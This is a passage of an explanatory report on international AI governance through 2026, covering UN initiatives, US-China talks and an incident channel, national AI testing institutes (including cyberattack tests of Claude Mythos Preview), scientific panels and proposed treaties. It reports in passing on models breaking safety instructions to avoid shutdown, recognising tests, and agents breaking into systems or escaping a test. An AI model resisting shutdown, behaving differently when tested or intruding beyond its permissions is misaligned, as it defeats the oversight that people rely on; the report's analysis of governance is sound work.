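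Even so, the Seoul commitments did more than the declarations around them. Only a few signatories had published a safety framework before May 2024, and at least seven more frameworks appeared in the following year. Some companies might have written one anyway, but several published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect.

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

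The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, as states had agreed to do in the Pact for the Future. The Dialogue does not cover military AI. Governments, companies and other groups attended its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in 2027.

All UN members can take part, which was not true of any earlier AI summit. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres says 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. He probably meant the smaller meetings where the leading AI countries had been setting the agenda.

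UN officials acknowledged that the organisation could impose little. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the present climate. He expected companies and countries to apply national rules across borders instead.

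Some of the officials in Geneva saw more promise in technical standards. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy now leads work on a testing system based on it. Such standards could spread between countries as the oil tanker rules did. But as Stokel-Walker points out, whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. For example, a test of politeness in forty languages would reveal little about whether a model would resist being switched off.

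### Guterres's request at Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the General Assembly's high-level week that September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those speeches did not commit governments to act, however, and the summit's organisers had not planned to negotiate a text.

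Guterres used the occasion to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support for countries that could not afford to do this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year and back it with independent, credible oversight. Speaking to the press at the close, he asked states only to "begin discussions", so it is unclear how much he expected them to finish by November 2027.

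Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be a structure for countries to build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Guterres told the summit that he did not want a single model for everyone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes an effort to make national assessments comparable, agree on common terms and share lessons from serious incidents. Guterres also warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards. Comparable assessments would help prevent this only if somebody could act against a country with poor results, and the proposal gives no one that power.

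According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, whereas low-income countries have six, which suggests why many governments would welcome help. More teams would protect poor countries from attacks that use AI, but they would do much less about a dangerous model in a laboratory in California or Beijing, which only the company or its own government could inspect. Guterres's framework therefore combines two jobs: improving defences, which dozens of countries could start next year, and controlling the most capable models, which depends on the few states where companies build them.

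Guterres has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. The hosts' closing declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The newspaper calls the declaration a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. Many of the participants' requests concerned access, including regional pools of the specialised chips that AI systems run on.

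Two leaders proposed ways to put pressure on AI companies. In a video message, Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He said companies should have to agree to its principles to gain access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the terms of sale to include the right to cut off a model in an emergency. She also thought a company should pay for the damage if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

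This resembles the trade penalties in Barrett and Dannenberg's models, and it too depends on the size of the participating market. A company could easily give up its sales in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it much harder to give up the whole European Union. Conditions on market access would also affect foreign companies whose governments refuse to join, as long as those companies want to sell abroad. They would not affect a military laboratory or a company that builds a dangerous model for its own use.

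Guterres leaves office at the end of December and has promised to recommend the framework to his successor. Judging by the fate of the Emergency Platform, twelve months is a short time for the same member states to agree on a framework with independent oversight.

### Early talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks dedicated to AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

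Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point when they met in Lima that November. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The promise was easy to make because neither government was known to want a machine in charge of that decision, and neither accepted any inspection of its command systems. Still, if either government later wanted to automate part of its nuclear command, it would have to break a public understanding between presidents, or at least dispute its meaning.

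The subject came up again in 2026 under President Trump, who wanted American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their talks as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

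| | China's foreign ministry | The White House |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "China-US AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to AI" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Warning system | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |

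The American and Chinese accounts differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry kept to "AI". Taken literally, the American term would limit the channel to machines far more capable than people and exclude most of the accidents that prompted it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, uses the term for AI in general, so the difference probably has more to do with politics than with scope, though a written definition would remove the doubt.

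### What would trigger the incident channel

The day after the White House announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what type of incident would trigger a warning or what the warning would contain. By mid-November, Bessent had said that either side should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel, what counted as serious, or what either side should do after an alert.

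Analysts have suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and wanted both presidents to learn quickly of any incident that involved nuclear command systems.

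If every break-in by an agent counted, officials might receive so many alerts that they stopped treating them as urgent, but a threshold that counted only a hospital shutdown might delay the warning until the other side had begun to suspect an attack. Triolo also pointed out that before governments could warn each other of serious incidents, each would have to make its own companies report them.

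If an American company's agent escaped a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company, Washington would have a strong reason to tell Beijing, which might otherwise blame the American military. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But Beijing would need some reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had attacked would have good reason to give the same one. Records of the agent's activity might help settle the question, though they could also reveal how the model works. If an agent instead escaped inside its own country and did no visible damage abroad, the government there would gain little by admitting it. The other government might need the information most in that case, because its own country's laboratories could have the same flaw.

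The Cold War precedent suggests that the details could take years. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They could describe such an accident in a sentence, and both knew what a nuclear detonation was, but no comparable description of an AI incident exists yet.

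### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned comparing testing methods.

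When Xi and Trump discussed AI, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. His tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

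It is less clear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Afterwards, neither seems to have published a list of delegates or an agreed text, or to have announced that the incident channel was working. The presidents' conversation may have been the November exchange. If officials also held a technical session, they did not publicise it.

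Bessent did report one result, saying on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). At one point in the interview, he said people would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include an air-defence system choosing to fire at an incoming missile. At another point in the same interview, he said the rule applied only to major military operations. The Chinese account of Xi's remarks refers to human control in general and does not mention the armed forces.

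Even the narrower version goes further than the 2024 understanding because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. The use of a nuclear weapon is easy to recognize, whereas the two armed forces could disagree about what makes an operation major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in three seconds is really involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

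The US and China kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent through data centres abroad. Chinese ministries objected, but the presidents met anyway. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship can support. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both still see some use in talking, and Triolo has suggested, as a practical next step, giving the incident channel a dedicated technical staff, who could work from governments' existing AI safety institutions.

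## AI safety institutes and scientific panels

The institutions Triolo had in mind are government teams that test AI models. Most of these teams began as AI safety institutes in 2023 or 2024. Two international panels of scientists, one started by Britain and the other by the UN, also review the wider evidence. All these bodies produce knowledge, which is close to a pure public good once published, because one competent test can serve every government. But testers often depend on what a developer lets them see, and they keep some of their most sensitive findings secret.

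### The British and American institutes

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's job was to test new models, do research on making them safer, and keep ministers and other governments informed, so that rapid advances would not take them by surprise. It is part of the science ministry, employs more than 100 technical staff and has a budget of about £66 million a year.

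The American government announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It started with a much smaller staff than the British institute, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

Neither government gave its institute a legal right to examine a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest, by requiring developers of very large models to report the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The American institute has relied on agreements such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also depends on companies' consent. In its 2024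 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed any.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to be industry's main point of contact for testing, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against foreign regulation he considered burdensome.

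The British change did little to reduce work on existential risk. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The renamed American center still tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but it also promotes American interests, which could make its findings harder to trust. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on American models. That may well be true, but Chinese officials would have reason to want the finding checked independently.

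### How Britain tested Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute did not include the terms of its access there, so readers cannot tell how long the testers had or whether Anthropic had put anything off limits.

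Some of the tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these challenges test one skill at a time, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

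Mythos Preview attempted the attack ten times, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt. It took over the whole network in three attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps.

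In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the network in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In three of ten attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the April version had never finished.

Ten attempts are too few to establish an exact success rate. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each at the company network and succeeded nine times in total, the newer one would get six or more of those successes almost one time in five by luck. The industrial result makes real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that simulation before.

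The simulations were also easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems after gaining access to their network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute is building harder tests with active defences.

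### What happens after a bad result

The institute can report its findings to the company and ministers and publish a warning, but it cannot stop a release, fine a developer or order changes to a model. Anthropic itself decided to restrict access to Mythos Preview. After the April test, the institute advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and referred them to a certification scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This advice could reduce the damage from any similar model, including one whose developer had never spoken to the institute.

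A company may act on a bad result voluntarily. In 2025 the American center found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let an outsider take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. It also worked with the British institute, which had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Companies want to fix security flaws too, but if an institute found a model too dangerous to release at all, the company would have to give up revenue to follow its advice.

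Governments may have other powers to withdraw a model. At a UN briefing on 1 July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter said that the American government "took away Mythos and Fable 5", two Anthropic models, and had restored access the previous night. The source is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*. The reporter did not say which power the government had used or whether a test by the American center had prompted the withdrawal.

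### Ten members, three joint exercises

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its 2024 mission statement lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The same ten were members in 2026. Most rely on developers' cooperation, although the European Commission can also use powers under EU law.

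The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes its work better, because members mainly compare ways of testing models and have no common procedure for acting on what they find.

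By mid-2025 they had carried out three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | What members tested | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One openly available model, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | Small differences in method |
| Early 2025 | Two openly available models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts | Quality of translation, and whether a person or another AI model graded the answers |
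| Mid-2025 | AI agents, on data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | Test settings, and whether graders read the full record of an agent's actions |

These exercises show that two countries can test the same model and get different results without either making an obvious mistake. In the British cyber tests, for example, models completed more steps as the institute gave them more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. An institute that used only 10 million would probably have rated the model less dangerous. The joint exercises were mainly about method, though, and did not measure how often national institutes agree.

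Members have since tried to remove some of the differences. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, set up models, score answers and get a model to perform at its best. The last point matters because testers who prompt a model carelessly can underestimate what it can do.

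Secrecy makes agreement harder to check. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be as open as possible about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing it could help attackers, and developers might train future models on it, which would ruin the test. As a result, the tests that matter most for existential risk will be the hardest for other scientists to repeat.

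### Where China takes part

China does not belong to the network. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, companies and state-backed research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that presents itself as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is not a single government laboratory, and it has not taken part in the network's joint exercises.

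Chinese specialists do contribute elsewhere. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, contributed to the British-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are Chinese and two are American. Chinese experts also work on the ITU's testing system and, according to Stokel-Walker, lead its new group on AI in robots and other machines.

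The US and Chinese governments therefore read some of the same scientific reviews but do not test models together through the network. If they disagreed about a new model, they would have no joint test results to refer to. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so foreign institutes can test those without China's cooperation. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose developers mostly keep them on their own servers.

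### How governments appoint and control the panels

Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. He published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, for which 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the text.

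The report's secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, so one government does much of the organising for everyone else. In February 2026 *Time* reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition, had declined to support the second.

The UN panel has a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. The rules do not provide for governments to approve or amend the panel's findings.

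The Assembly adopted these rules without a vote in August 2025, but the following February the United States demanded a vote on the members. Guterres said reviewers had selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The American delegate called the selection opaque and said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it. Newsday reports that China and Russia voted in favour.

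Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian expert might have a conflict of interest, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish rules for weighing evidence and settling disagreements.

Both AI panels differ from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments and other organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments makes the selection. The authors write the technical chapters, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

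| | Bengio's report | UN panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A chair commissioned by Britain | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints | An elected bureau of scientists |
| Governments' control over the text | None; they nominate advisers | None after appointing members | They approve the main summary line by line |
| Usual interval | About a year | A year | Five to nine years |

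Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later, but it gives every delegation a chance to weaken them. In 2014 governments removed graphs of emissions growth by country income level from the summary of a climate report. The material remained in the full report, which far fewer officials read. The process is also slow for a technology that can change noticeably between two drafts.

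The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise. A council could revise the wording of the AI report, but each change would need a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block it. The General Assembly did not adopt this idea. Under the rules the Assembly chose, the United States could not delay the panel's first report, but it could dismiss the report as the work of a body it had voted against.

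A panel that is independent of governments may still depend on others. Candidates for the UN panel must disclose conflicts of interest, but the Assembly did not require the disclosures to be published. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* calls for itemised public declarations and notes that one of the panel's donors, the Omidyar Network Fund, is a private fund with roots in technology wealth. Germany, Japan and Spain also supported the panel. According to the article, the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

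### What the UN panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the members had written the report in about a month and a half. It reviews existing research, with chapters on science, the economy, security, human rights and other subjects. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

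The panel concluded that AI was improving faster than people's ability to measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make important decisions but may have it only when it is too late to act. Bostrom made much the same argument against learning from existential disasters by trial and error.

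Bengio's report and the UN panel treat loss of control somewhat differently. In the first edition of the report, Bengio and his co-authors defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They found broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this, but great disagreement about the next several years. In the 2026 edition, they still thought that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but noted progress in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use.

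The UN panel put more emphasis on present weaknesses. It warned that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI agents more freedom, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. Nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel's conclusions are compatible with those in Bengio's report, because it did not claim that today's systems could escape human control permanently.

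The UN panel's agreement with the earlier report is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the report. As evidence that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, the panel cites a 2024 survey of AI deception that predates many of the agents the panel discusses. A laboratory test showing that a model can resist shutdown does not establish how often it would do so in ordinary use.

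Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation before all the members would accept them. The need for agreement makes the report hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it also favours harms that have already happened over disasters that have not. The members warned of "catastrophic outcomes" without estimating how likely these were or saying which ones humanity could recover from. A government could use the report to justify more testing, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

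The General Assembly also barred the panel from studying military AI, so the members left out autonomous weapons and military risks from chemical and biological technology. The panel also cannot assess the risk of an accident involving AI in a nuclear command system, which could be far worse than most civilian harms.

The panel also does not recommend policies. The Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Governments must draw their own conclusions at the UN's yearly dialogue on AI, which also cannot bind them.

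The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at the session that begins in September 2027. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that building on the report is a key task for the next Secretary-General. They belong to an advocacy group that had proposed an international AI panel to the UN, so they have an interest in the panel's survival.

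### Who decides what testers see

Neither panel runs its own tests, so both depend partly on information from AI companies. The UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concluded that without standard, independent assessments like those for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

A developer can limit an evaluation without refusing it. It can provide the model only a few days before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on, or provide a different version from the one it later sells. It can also let testers send questions to a model but not examine the calculations inside it. This last restriction is becoming more serious as models learn to recognise tests. Researchers have built tools that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but testers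 can't use them without access to that activity.

Companies have not always kept their promises of early access. *Politico* reported in April 2024, five months after Bletchley, that most of the leading developers had not let the British institute test a model before release. The institute has tested many more since, so cooperation can improve without a law. But when no evaluation of a model has been published, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer refused, the institute ran out of time, or officials kept the result secret.

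The British institute responds that it offers a second check and does not certify any model as safe. Developers remain responsible for what they release. Both institutes also cite the practical results of cooperation, including the flaws that OpenAI fixed. Companies can share unreleased models and technical details quickly when they trust the testers, and government experts can contribute knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company may lack. A legal right of access would not by itself provide skilled staff or good tests.

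France's institute makes a related argument for modest, well-chosen evaluations. It recommends that testers with limited time, access and expertise ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The British institute's tests often inform advice to a developer or a warning to organisations that might be attacked. Such tests can be valuable even when the developer has withheld something, provided the testers state clearly what they could not examine.

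This is a good defence of voluntary testing as a way to find faults that companies are willing to fix. It is much weaker when a developer expects a result that would delay a profitable release, because that developer has the most reason to restrict access. If one company withdrew, the institute could still test its public products, but not a more capable model that the company used only internally.

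## Treaties and proposed treaty bodies for AI

A government institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. A treaty could make companies allow testing, because governments that joined would have to pass laws binding their own companies. States have signed two international agreements devoted to AI, but the first provides no inspectors and the founders of the second have not announced any. Researchers, company executives and, since September 2026, a group of national leaders have proposed stronger bodies.

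### What states have signed

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists ten first signatories, among them the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life.

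The convention takes effect about three months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but counts only towards the five because it is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified it.

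The convention's exemptions matter more here than its slow ratification. Its binding rules apply to public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, as Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* explains. For other companies, each state may apply the same rules or choose different measures. States need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally before most of the convention's duties applied.

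States that join the convention must assess the risks of AI systems and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. A government could use that clause against a system that threatened many lives, but the convention does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Members check each other by exchanging reports.

The second agreement, led by China, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reports that 29 countries signed it on 16 July 2026, including China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and Guterres attended the ceremony. Its stated aims, to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, are broad enough to include catastrophic risk, but China has not said that the organisation will set safety limits or carry out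 inspections. The United States is not a member, so any rules the organisation wrote would not apply to the American laboratories.

Governments are negotiating separately over weapons that select their own targets. Hickok and colleagues note that a group of government experts is working towards a binding agreement under a 1980s convention on conventional weapons. Such an agreement could save civilians in wartime, but it would not limit how powerful companies can make their civilian models.

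### Four jobs a new body could do

Proposals for an international AI body differ mainly in the job they give it. It could set standards, inspect laboratories, do the research itself or stop research that is too dangerous.

Setting standards requires the least of states. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies, somewhat as the UN's aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. Members could then refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. Like other trade penalties, this would work only on countries that wanted to sell abroad, and only if enough large markets took part.

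The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that work on superintelligence would eventually need a similar agency, and Guterres expressed support for the idea that year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The comparison is useful because it separates the question of who may have a technology from the question of how others can check. But nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied in minutes, so inspectors would have to watch the machines that produce it. Even the atomic agency missed Iraq's undeclared sites, and it had existed for 13 years before a treaty obliged most countries to accept its full inspections.

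Some proposals would remove the reason to race by pooling research, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The United States had made a similar proposal in 1946, when it offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was in place. A single AI project would face the same dispute over who gives up a lead first, and its members would also have to agree on who controls the result.

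The most demanding task for an AI treaty is to stop development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drafts a moratorium that borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The cap would limit how much computing developers may use to train a model.

A UN advisory body considered some of these options in *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. It did not recommend an international AI agency yet, but said that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. It instead recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and states created both in 2025. Starting with the less contentious institutions was sensible, since a new agency would have had no agreed rules to enforce. But the advisory body did not specify how serious the risks had to become, so governments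 could keep postponing a decision on an agency.

### From public appeals to the leaders' call

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. In it, more than 200 public figures asked states to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, such as commanding nuclear weapons or copying itself without human control, and to enforce the agreement robustly. States had reached no such agreement by late November 2026.

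A month after Ressa's announcement, another group called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed the call. Red lines are easier to negotiate one by one, because a state can accept a ban on AI-designed pathogens while rejecting everything else. A ban on superintelligence requires a way to tell when developers are getting close to building it, though it does not exist yet.

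On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders were not among them.

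The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

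The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the call as a demand for binding safety measures. That is a fair description of what the leaders want, but the call itself is not binding and defines no thresholds. A rule for convening states would still improve on the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, because governments would meet when a model became capable of serious harm, without waiting for an accident. Guterres welcomed the call, but the framework he asked for in Barbados two months later would not be a treaty.

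The absence of Britain and France does not prove that they object. When the UN Security Council discussed AI two days after the launch, the French foreign minister called for an international framework, and his British counterpart said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation and emergency arrangements, while the American representative opposed a global regulatory body.

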